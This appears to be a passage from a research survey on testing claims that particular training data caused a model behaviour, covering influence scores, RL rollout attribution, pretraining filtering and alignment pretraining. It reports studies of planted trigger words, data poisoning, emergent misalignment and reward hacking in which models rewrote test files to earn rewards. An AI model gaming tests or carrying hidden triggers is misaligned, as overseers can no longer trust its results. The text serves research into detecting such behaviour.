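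That result alone could mean that the ranking had missed the responsible pairs. Random subsets give stronger evidence that no small group is responsible. Half of the dataset came from two teacher models, a strong one that wrote the accepted answers and a weak one that wrote the rejected ones. About 75,000 random pairs from this half were enough to produce the full rate of sycophancy, so a developer could discard over 70% of the whole dataset without reducing it. A second selection method, designed to find the 25,000 most sycophantic pairs, did little better than choosing 25,000 at random.

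Reading the data would not have helped much either. Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of the behaviour, and accepted and rejected answers agreed with the user at about the same rate, roughly 6%.

Treating the choice of teachers as the training unit revealed the cause. The trained model's sycophancy rate was 35% when the strong teacher's answers were accepted and the weak teacher's rejected, and 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger teachers tended to be more sycophantic, so differences in general ability may account for part of this relationship. The reversal still shows that the answer pairs have a large effect together, even though removing tens of thousands of them has none.

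Askin and colleagues also found that a teacher model can pass on a trait through harmless-looking text. They trained models on a misaligned teacher's answers to general prompts, after removing the visibly misaligned answers. The trained models gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, up from 7%. When the teacher answered mathematics problems instead, the rate was 26%. The choice of data affected how much misalignment the models picked up, but a search for harmful documents alone would have found no cause.

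### From features to documents

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace emergent misalignment to the kind of web text that might have prepared a model for it. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, to find the features that grew stronger during misaligned fine-tuning. One of these features responds to attempts to give a chatbot an evil persona. Artificially strengthening it caused a normal model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

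They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated such features. The top documents often concerned villains, domination and manipulation. This part of the evidence is correlational, because a document can activate a feature without having helped create it. Vetter and colleagues point out that the documents came from a public substitute for the models' undisclosed training data.

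Fine-tuning on the retrieved human-written documents, lightly edited into question-and-answer form, produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, the rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents.

The topic therefore has some effect, but so does either the form of the examples or the machine-written style. Each rate for the attributed documents came from answers to only eight questions, and all training runs used the same random seed, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. None of these experiments measures what would happen if a developer removed the documents from pretraining.

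### Deleting an example and rewriting it

Deleting training examples with high influence scores may have little effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, selected 2.5% of a general fine-tuning dataset by influence, then deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. They kept the order of the data fixed and made the same changes to random examples for comparison. Their main test measured whether four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects that were not reliably larger than those for random examples. Rewriting the responses had large effects in both directions.

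The table shows a second test, of whether OLMo 2 7B refuses harmful requests. The selected examples are those predicted to encourage refusal, based on their influence scores. The scores in the table are from HarmBench, where higher is safer, and the unmodified dataset gave 0.841.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.825 | 0.806 |
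| Double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Responses rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Responses rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

The influence scores did not predict the effects of reweighting. Deleting the selected examples did not lower safety more than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight did not raise it. Rewriting the selected examples to discourage refusal lowered safety much more than rewriting random ones did, so the scores did identify places where new text has a strong effect, though not necessarily the examples that had taught the model to refuse.

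Paulo and colleagues found a clearer advantage for influence-based removal, but they removed a fifth of a narrow dataset in which every example taught bad advice. A general dataset probably contains many other examples that teach refusal, so removing the selected 2.5% may have little effect. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require removing larger groups.

### Using one model's scores on another

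An auditor who computes influence scores on a small open model may not be able to apply them to a larger or closed one. Paulo and colleagues compared scores across ten Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. For bad advice about cars, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement between models.

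Retraining gave similar results. Scores from other models usually separated more harmful from less harmful examples to some extent, but OLMo's own scores worked best for filtering OLMo's data. Scores did not always transfer well, even between similar models. When used to filter data for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, scores from the 14-billion-parameter version were only half as effective as the smaller model's own scores.

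One reason may be that the effect of fine-tuning data depends on what a model learned earlier. Askin and colleagues tested this with a small model and an artificial language, which let them control the pretraining data. For the hardest task, the spread of misalignment to other subjects rose from 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned examples in pretraining increased from about a third to 100%. For the easiest task, it hardly changed. Influence scores are therefore specific to a model and its training history, and an auditor who uses scores from another model should confirm them by retraining the model in question.

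### A checklist for filtering results

A filtering result supports an attribution claim only if the experiment rules out simpler explanations for the change.

| Check | Explanation it addresses | Evidence from the career-advice study |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an equal number of random examples | Any loss of data would have had the same effect | Random removal left the rate at about 45%, against 40% for the most influential examples |
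| Remove the examples that a harmfulness classifier ranks highest | The method only finds text that looks harmful | Removing WildGuard's top fifth had no significant effect |
| Keep the number of training steps constant | The model changed because it trained for less time | Repeating some of the remaining examples to make up the steps made almost no difference |
| Train with several initialisations and data orders | One run happened to give a high or low rate | Each condition had four initialisations and three data orders |
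| Test on prompts that played no part in the scoring | The method selected examples to suit the test questions | Scores based on one category of questions also predicted misalignment on the other two |

If removing the suspected examples doesn't change the behaviour, the investigator should also train some models on those examples alone and others on small random subsets of the full dataset. If both kinds of model show the behaviour, the suspected examples can cause it but so can many others, and a filter would have to remove far more of the data.

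## Checking claims about behaviour learned in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data during training, whereas the examples in the fine-tuning experiments on bad advice all existed before training began. The model answers a prompt or acts in a simulated environment, a grader gives the result a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers call each recorded attempt a rollout.

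Reinforcement learning adds another kind of interaction between examples. An early rollout changes the model, which then produces different rollouts later. Removing one rollout can therefore change much of the data that comes after it.

The problem matters for safety because rewards can teach more than developers intend. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that rewarding models for wrong answers in narrow subjects made them broadly misaligned, especially if they had no earlier safety training. In a milder case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers with such words over other answers to the same problem. The habit also grew, by nearly the same proportion, in answers without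 the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then found many examples with these words in the supervised training data of a later model, where they could reinforce the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it does not report retraining with only one of these changes, so the effect of each is unknown.

### Replay and interventional effects

The effect of leaving out a rollout depends on what one assumes about the later data. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Amit Rege defines two effects. In both, training is unchanged until the update from the chosen rollout, which the model skips. For the replay effect, the model then trains on exactly the same later rollouts as in the original run. For the interventional effect, it trains on later rollouts that it generates itself after the skipped update. The two effects are the same when the dataset is fixed.

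Let c be a possible sequence of later rollouts. Its probability is q₁(c) if the model trains on the chosen rollout and q₀(c) if the model skips it. The final behaviour scores after training on c are v₁(c) and v₀(c). The expected replay effect is

Σ q₁(c)[v₁(c) − v₀(c)],

and the interventional effect is

Σ q₁(c)v₁(c) − Σ q₀(c)v₀(c).

It follows that

interventional effect = expected replay effect + Σ [q₁(c) − q₀(c)] v₀(c).

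The last term is the shift in future data. It is large if the chosen rollout makes some sequences much more likely and those sequences lead to unusually high or low scores. Rege proves the corresponding formula for a slight change in the rollout's weight.

### A two-round example

The two effects can have opposite signs. Rege proves this with a bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, that give rewards at different rates. The numbers below follow the construction in the proof.

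The left arm always gives a reward of 1. The right arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The learner starts with a probability of 1/4 of pulling the left arm. After each reward of 1, it raises the log-odds of the arm it pulled by the step size divided by the probability of pulling that arm, so a reward from an arm it rarely pulls has a larger effect. It makes no update after a reward of 0.

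In the first round, the learner pulls the left arm and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.275, this raises the probability of pulling the left arm from 1/4 to 1/2. The step size in the second round is 1.5. The behaviour score is the learner's final probability of pulling the left arm.

| Second round | Chance with the first update | Chance without it | Final score with the first update | Final score without it |
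|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm, paid | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Right arm, paid | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Right arm, not paid | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The average final score in the original process is 0.5226. Replay keeps the original probabilities but uses the scores without the first update, which gives an average of 0.5282. The expected replay effect is −0.0056, as if the first reward had slightly discouraged the learner from pulling the left arm. If the learner instead collects new data without the first update, the average is 0.2960, and the interventional effect is +0.2266. The shift in future data accounts for the difference of 0.2322 between the two effects.

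Replay gets the sign wrong because it includes the larger step taken by a learner that skips the first update, but does not account for how much less often that learner would take it. When the left arm gives a reward in the second round, the learner's log-odds rise by 1.5/0.25 = 6 instead of 3, but it would pull the left arm only half as often.

The example uses large steps. For bandits of this kind, Rege proves that the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the probability of each arm stays well away from 0 and 1. But the bound on the gap grows with the number of remaining rounds, and a language model assigns most possible answers a probability close to 0, so the result gives little reassurance about a long training run.

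### When logged data are enough

Replays alone cannot identify the interventional effect in general. Rege proves that this is true even when an investigator knows the probability of every later sequence in the original process and the result of replaying each sequence with any weight on the chosen rollout.

The proof uses an environment where the second round produces a 0 or a 1, and that result is the final score, whatever the model learned before. In the original process, each result has a probability of one half. In every replay, the first rollout appears to have no effect, because fixing the second result also fixes the score. But skipping the first rollout might lower the probability of a 1 to 0.12 in one environment and raise it to 0.88 in another. The interventional effect would then be +0.38 in the first environment and −0.38 in the second, while the replays would look the same in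 both.

Logged data are sufficient in a narrower class of problems. The model must affect later data only through its actions, and the investigator must know both the update rule and the probability the model gives each action. There must also be overlap, meaning that anything the altered model might do had some chance of occurring in the original process. Finally, the investigator must be able to work out the final score from the logged data. The investigator can then replay each logged sequence without the chosen update and weight the resulting score by

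w(c) = Π π₀(aₛ | xₛ) / π₁(aₛ | xₛ),

where π₁ and π₀ are the probabilities of the logged action aₛ in situation xₛ with and without the update, and the product runs over the later rounds. In the bandit, the weight is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 when the learner pulled the left arm and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 when it pulled the right one. The weighted average of the replayed scores is 0.2960, the correct value, and the calculation does not require the arms' payment rates.

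Language model training can meet the first condition if the prompts come from a fixed list and the grader sees only the answers. It may not meet the condition if developers choose prompts by running unlogged tests on the current model. Rege proves that identification fails if prompts or rewards depend on the model's internal state in an unknown way.

Even when the effect is identified, it may be infeasible to estimate from logs. The theorem assumes that the investigator knows how later data would vary across many runs with the same history, but a developer usually has only one run. The weights also become extreme over long sequences. If the probability ratios for 1,000 later rollouts varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 21,000 logged runs would provide roughly as much information as one new run. It is usually more practical to restart training from a checkpoint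 saved just before the rollout, several times with it and several without, and let the model generate new data each time.

### Scoring only recent rollouts

One way around the problem is to limit attribution to a single round of training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Snapshot of Influence* for PPO, a reinforcement learning method that alternates between collecting a batch of data and training on it. The data are fixed within a round, so the researchers could score each record with TracIn. One of their targets was an estimate of the model's total reward.

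To test the scores, Hu and colleagues removed records with negative scores and repeated the training round from the same starting point. This improved performance in the games and control tasks they tried. Filtering in every round reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20–67%. However, removing all the negatively scored records was often worse than removing only some, which they attribute to non-additive effects.

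The scores leave out everything that happens after the round, including the data the updated model then generates. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to later rounds, with separate terms for a record's effect through later updates and through later data. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, some records that helped stabilise the craft looked harmful within one round but were beneficial over several.

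Liu and colleagues also found that the term for later data made almost no difference to accuracy. With or without it, the linear datamodelling score was about 0.19 on one simulated walking task and 0.22 on another. But the test covered only two rounds, so the altered model could collect different data only once. They caution that the term may matter more in other settings.

### Supervised examples that reinforcement learning amplifies

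Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already had supervised training, and the two stages can interact. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. They gave models arithmetic puzzles and a file of tests, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the tests.

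Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone and hardly cheated after this fine-tuning, but after both stages it cheated on about 96% of the puzzles. The stages complemented each other in this model, but Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat even after both.

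This comparison removes the whole fine-tuning stage, so it does not isolate the effect of the cheating examples. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used datasets of 2,000 examples and varied the share that involved cheating. Three small models took longer to start cheating with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. The researchers conclude that the share matters, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents does. But in a dataset of fixed size, the number and the share rise together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

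### BehaviorTrace and a planted trigger word

Nautiyal (*Which Rollout Taught It That?*, 2026) built BehaviorTrace to test whether attribution methods can find the rollouts behind a known behaviour. The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten examples, then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO. This method generates several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The behaviour score is the share of 20 test prompts that the model answers with the planted word.

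The causal evidence comes from a closely matched earlier setup, in which the bonus was available throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the score by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on three random seeds. Retraining without an equal number of other rollouts, chosen at random, did not change the score on any seed.

The mean drop is 0.27, but with only three seeds the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.53. In the main setup, three seeds with identical settings had final scores of 1.000, 0.400 and 0.700. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. On one seed the score stayed at about 0.65 after the removal, because the ten supervised examples had already taught the model the association. Nautiyal does not specify whether the retrained models generated new later rollouts, so the drops could be either replay effects or interventional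 effects.

The gradient methods did worse than they first appeared to. In the main setup, about 1,500 of the 16,000 rollouts received the bonus. Each method selected that many top-ranked rollouts, and the table shows what share of them had received the bonus.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gradient of the planted behaviour | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
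| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Most recent rollouts only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient similarity did more than four times as well as chance, but so did a ranking that used no information about the behaviour. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward within groups, which produced large gradients, so gradient size showed which steps had a training signal. These methods also gave every rollout in a step the same score. Among rollouts from the early steps with any training signal, every method did about as well as chance. The local method of Hu and colleagues found none of the boosted rollouts because its window covered only the end of training.

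Nautiyal then calculated separate gradients for individual rollouts. These were new answers generated from a checkpoint at step 100, because the logs did not contain the original text. The test was whether a method could rank answers with the planted word above other answers to the same prompt. At that step, 82–93% of answers contained the word, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking answers by their probability under the model worked at least as well as the gradient methods.

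After a correction for this, gradient similarity had AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds, and gradient size had AUCs of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. With a new set of answers from the same checkpoint, the AUC for similarity on seed 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than chance.

The gradient of the planted word alone consistently pointed in a similar direction, across seeds, to a target built from real answers containing the word. Scoring individual words may therefore be more promising than scoring whole rollouts, though the experiment involved only one word.

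### A group effect without individual shares

Retraining measures the combined effect of the boosted rollouts but not any single rollout's share. The boosted rollouts may be largely redundant, since hundreds of them reinforce the same word. An early rollout might also matter mainly because it made the word more common in later ones, and its replay effect would then differ from its interventional effect.

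A better gradient method alone would not settle this, because even a perfect AUC in the test on individual answers would show only that the method can detect answers containing QZXBT, which a text search can also do.

One author ran these experiments on one small model with one training algorithm. Supervised training had already introduced the behaviour before reinforcement learning strengthened it, and a single made-up word is easy to detect. The results show that popular attribution methods can fail in a simple case, but not how often they fail on larger models or on behaviours with no obvious wording, such as sycophancy, which can be spread over much of the training data.

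### Controls to ask for

Other experiments confirm how much reinforcement learning runs vary. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on programming problems and noted when reward hacking first appeared in at least half of a model's rollouts. The median onset in five runs differed from the median in five others with the same settings by about 24% on average. The order of the problems also had a large effect. Onset came 96.6% later on average with orders chosen by a simulator than with four standard orders, although one of the four put the problems most prone to hacking early.

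A claim that certain rollouts taught a model a behaviour needs the same retraining checks as a claim about fine-tuning data, including random removals, and the prompts should come in the same order in every run. Anyone judging such a claim should also ask for the following:

- A statement of whether the later rollouts were replayed or generated afresh. A claim about how the model would have turned out without the suspected data requires fresh ones.
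- The behaviour score before reinforcement learning began, and the score after reinforcement learning without the supervised examples.
- A ranking by gradient size alone and another by how probable the model finds each answer. An attribution method should beat both.
- The best result the method could possibly achieve. If it gives all rollouts in a step the same score, it cannot pick out individual ones.
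- Evidence that the gradients cover the relevant parameters. An early version of BehaviorTrace recorded only the first 65,536 and missed the planted word entirely.
- Results from several training seeds and several sets of generated answers, including those where the method failed.

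## Checking claims about pretraining data

Investigators can check a claim about fine-tuning data by retraining the model dozens of times, but nobody can do this with a frontier pretraining run. Even much smaller runs are expensive. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train, and the team could not afford to repeat any run with a new random seed. Askin and colleagues varied pretraining data only in an artificial language because they thought the same experiment in natural language would take too much computing.

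Pretraining data also repeats content in different words. Deleting one page that states a fact usually leaves many paraphrases, and a search for exact wording can miss the text a model learned from. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier memorisation experiment, their model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although none of those passages appeared verbatim in its training data.

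### Answers that no document contains

A model can also learn something that none of its training documents states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether a model could work out a dangerous fact from scattered hints after developers had removed every explicit mention of it. In one of five tasks, they gave five real cities, including Paris, labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models on 25,225 statements about the distances and directions between these labelled cities and known ones. Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled one, so no single statement revealed a location.

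After training the models, the researchers asked them what each city was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The models consistently gave a city's correct answer more often for that city's label than for the other labels. GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task when it instead saw up to 200 of the statements in a prompt. This suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the locations during training, not while answering.

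Simple geometry shows why document scores mislead here. One distance places a city on a circle, a second narrows its location to two points, and a third usually determines which point is correct. Suppose a model names Paris with probability 0.8 after training on at least three of the 5,045 statements about it, and never otherwise. Each statement then has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of about 0.00016, while their group effect is 0.8. Deleting the 5,000 highest-ranked statements would leave 45, more than enough for the model to name Paris with the same probability. Real models probably need far more than three statements, partly because the researchers added noise to the distances, but the statements could still be highly redundant.

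The model needs both the distance statements and the text that taught it geography in pretraining to produce the answer, so leave-one-out effects would assign the whole answer to each. An investigator who searches the top-ranked documents for the answer will find only distances to places such as Sydney.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied inference from an observed behaviour to a description that explains it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' answers. After a conversation that included at least one German answer, the model said its name was Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when the conversation included none. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none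 of the three.

In their second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in several rounds to use more words that begin with a vowel, the habit of another of the chatbots. A model that had first trained on the descriptions reached the same share of these words after four rounds as an ordinary GPT-4o did after seven. The descriptions changed how much the model learned from later examples, an interaction that a score for either set of documents alone would miss.

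### Smaller proxy models

A developer who cannot retrain a large model can train small ones with and without the suspected data. This assumes that the data affect small and large models in the same direction, and by a similar amount if the claim includes a number.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) measured how well small language models predict which training data will give a large model a low loss. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets, six from single sources and four assembled by selection methods, and compared the models' losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the largest, generally agreed closely with it, even on some tasks where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. The smallest models were much less reliable on two question-answering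 tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

These results compare entire training sets, so they do not show that the effect of one source within a corpus transfers across scales. They also do not cover behaviours such as hostility, and a high correlation does not show that effects are equally large at both scales. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores across scales only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, attribution scores from models 1,000 times smaller achieved a linear datamodelling score of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the large model's own, but both values are low.

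Results from small models also depend on the measure and training settings. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models' benchmark accuracy is noisy or at chance, and that loss on general text correlates poorly with performance on downstream tasks. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) finds that small models trained with standard settings can rank data recipes unreliably. Lowering the small models' learning rate raised the rank correlation with large models above 0.92 for all three architectures tested.

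For behaviours that depend on inference, a proxy model may show no effect because the model is too small. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in every comparison Treutlein and colleagues ran between them, and GPT-4o mini failed where GPT-4o succeeded. Before relying on a negative result, an investigator should confirm that the proxy can show the behaviour.

### Continuing from a checkpoint

Another option is to continue pretraining from a saved checkpoint with and without the suspected text, and then put both branches through the later training stages. This assumes that the text has the same effect at the checkpoint as it did where it originally appeared in training. If the model had already trained on similar text before the checkpoint, the comparison shows only the effect of adding more.

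In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show how much the timing matters. They took a checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens and trained six branches from it, each on 500 million tokens of one kind of text. For example, one branch received educational web text, and another received descriptions of harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

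After fine-tuning, the web and safety branches refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web branch and by 24 in the safety branch. An investigator who tested the models only after fine-tuning would have concluded that the safety text had no effect.

Two further branches trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, DPO lowered refusals by 35 points when the safety text came last and by 51 when it came first. The benefit also shrank when the branches started later, from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion, although the figure at 504 billion varied widely between seeds. A branch therefore measures the effect of adding text at one checkpoint, shortly before the later stages, rather than the effect of the original exposure.

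### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can also remove a whole category of text before pretraining begins. Interpreting the result then requires no assumption about whether the model was trained on that text earlier, but the result applies to everything the filter removes.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this approach to study hazardous biological knowledge. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. To keep the amount of training constant, they trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data.

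The researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability when it could not compare the options, and on this test the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models also strongly resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, but they could still use such information if it appeared in the prompt.

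This experiment measures the combined effect of all the flagged documents on what the model knows without help. It does not show which of them mattered, and a list of terms also flags harmless biology documents. The experiment also provides some evidence about the scattered hints that concerned Treutlein and colleagues. Any hints left in the filtered corpus were not enough for these models to answer the questions, though a larger model might infer more from them.

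### Varying what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn how an AI is expected to behave from what people write about AI. To test this, they pretrained four models and gave each the same two sets of scenarios, 4,174 in total, with one aligned and one misaligned option per scenario. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text from the corpus. Two others trained on the full corpus plus synthetic documents about an AI's choices, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. These documents covered the situations in the first set of scenarios but not those in the second.

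| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% estimates the group effect of everything the filter flags, from safety research to science fiction about evil machines. It does not show that removing stories of misbehaving AI caused the drop, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable text. Each row comes from one training run, and the reported margins of error reflect variation between prompt wordings, not between runs.

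Tice and colleagues also added the aligned examples to the filtered corpus and got results comparable to those from adding them to the full corpus. The resulting model and three of those in the table form a four-arm test. Ordinary text about AI raised the misalignment rate by 14 points without the aligned examples and by roughly zero with them, an interaction of about −14 points. Part of this interaction may come from measuring in percentage points, since a change in odds that raises a rate from 31% to 45% would raise a 5% rate only to about 9%.

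Later training reversed the effect of adding misaligned examples. After identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained with these examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on the full corpus alone. The model with added aligned examples kept its advantage. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the full corpus alone. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a related interaction, in which two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had previously trained on different documents. A claim about the effects of pretraining data therefore has to specify the later training stages as well.

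*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI trained it on roughly 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents, then gave it reasoning training without safety training. On the original questions, the models differed in the expected direction, but by less. In most chat tests, both kinds of documents gave similar results, equal to or better than those of a model trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

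OpenAI added the documents only after ordinary pretraining, so its experiment was not an exact repetition. Still, the results of Tice and colleagues so far support only a claim about the choices one size of model makes in fictional scenarios, not the general claim that stories about AI determine how AI systems behave.

### The price of validation

For small models, researchers can still check attributions by retraining from scratch. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to find out which sentences help a model learn a rule without directly showing it. For example, a model should learn to prefer "themselves" to "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has a simpler structure, but it ranked among the most influential sentences for this rule.

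The researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, then used influence functions to rank the sentences for each phenomenon. They set aside the sentences that showed the phenomenon directly, removed the top 60,000 of the rest and retrained from the same starting parameters. For comparison, they also removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

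In every case, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random ones did. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences selected for a different phenomenon had a median effect of only 0.3 points, so the method had not just found text that was useful for everything. Removing sentences chosen for sharing words with the test had a smaller effect, which counts against word overlap as the explanation.

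For five phenomena, the researchers could also remove 60,000 direct examples, which lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones did. But they chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, so the comparison does not show that direct examples matter less in general.

Retraining confirmed that the selected groups mattered, but it did not test the score of any single sentence. Dai and colleagues caution that the scores do not predict the size of an effect and may miss redundant sentences. A 3-point drop could mean that the selected sentences matter little, or that the rest of the corpus can replace them.

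Training the 270 comparison models and the five originals took about 5,700 H100-hours, while computing the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful chips. Tice and colleagues report 20,000 H100-hours per model, and at that rate 270 retrainings would take 5.4 million H100-hours.

### Explaining the past and choosing future data

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves pretraining decisions. A ranking of documents is useful mainly for the training run it came from, but an explanation of why some documents helped could become a rule for choosing new text. The paper proposes testing such rules on new corpora against methods that need less compute, such as text classifiers. Each approach would get the same total compute, including any used for attribution, and the paper's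 position fails if the rules do not perform better.

Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they discuss work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the most influential tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated outliers. Penalising small clusters of influential tokens during pretraining then cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Matlin and colleagues note that all these tests used the same corpus, so the penalty might not work on another.

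It is sensible to judge a curation tool by how well it chooses data, but a tool that does this well may not explain why an existing model misbehaves. If a training set already contains two copies of the lock instructions, the copies together caused the behaviour, but adding a third would have no effect. If it contains only the first half of the instructions, that half has had no effect so far, but adding the second half would produce the behaviour.

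Matlin and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. They define the future value of data relative to a checkpoint, a data mixture and the remaining training budget, and they note that a successful change does not prove the explanation behind it. Someone investigating a poisoned model still needs to know what caused its behaviour, even if knowing would not improve the next training run.

### Categories, sources and single documents

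A developer can often test a claim about a category of text by defining a filter for that category, removing the text it matches and pretraining a smaller model on the rest. The effect may be large enough to see in a few runs, as it was for biological knowledge.

Investigators can rarely test a claim about one document after training. Even if removing the document lowered the rate of a behaviour by one percentage point, which is more than a single page is likely to do, an investigator might need about 200 runs with it and 200 without, as in the earlier example. At 20,000 H100-hours per run, testing that one claim would take 8 million H100-hours. Investigators can use attribution scores to decide which document to suspect, but the scores cannot replace this comparison.

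A claim about a source, such as a news archive, is easier to test if the source is large or has information that appears nowhere else. A random training order can also provide evidence about recall, though only for groups of texts.

### Records that make later tests possible

Developers can make more claims testable by leaving out some sources at random before pretraining. Suppose a developer excludes 100 of a corpus's 10,000 sources. An auditor can later score how well the model predicts text from each source and compare the average scores of the included and excluded groups, which should not differ systematically in date or subject. If the sources have little effect on one another's scores, the standard error of the difference is about a tenth of the standard deviation between sources, so an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations would probably be detectable. Near-duplicate sources have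 to be included or excluded together, because copies left in the corpus could hide the effect.

This holdout gives only an average, and any particular source has just a 1% chance of being in it. One holdout also can't show which sources affect a broad behaviour such as hostility. But developers often train many small models while choosing a data mixture. If they drew a new random list of sources for each model, the runs would provide the subsets needed to fit a datamodel. Investigators can also measure the effect of first exposure by training a checkpoint on a source that was excluded from its earlier training.

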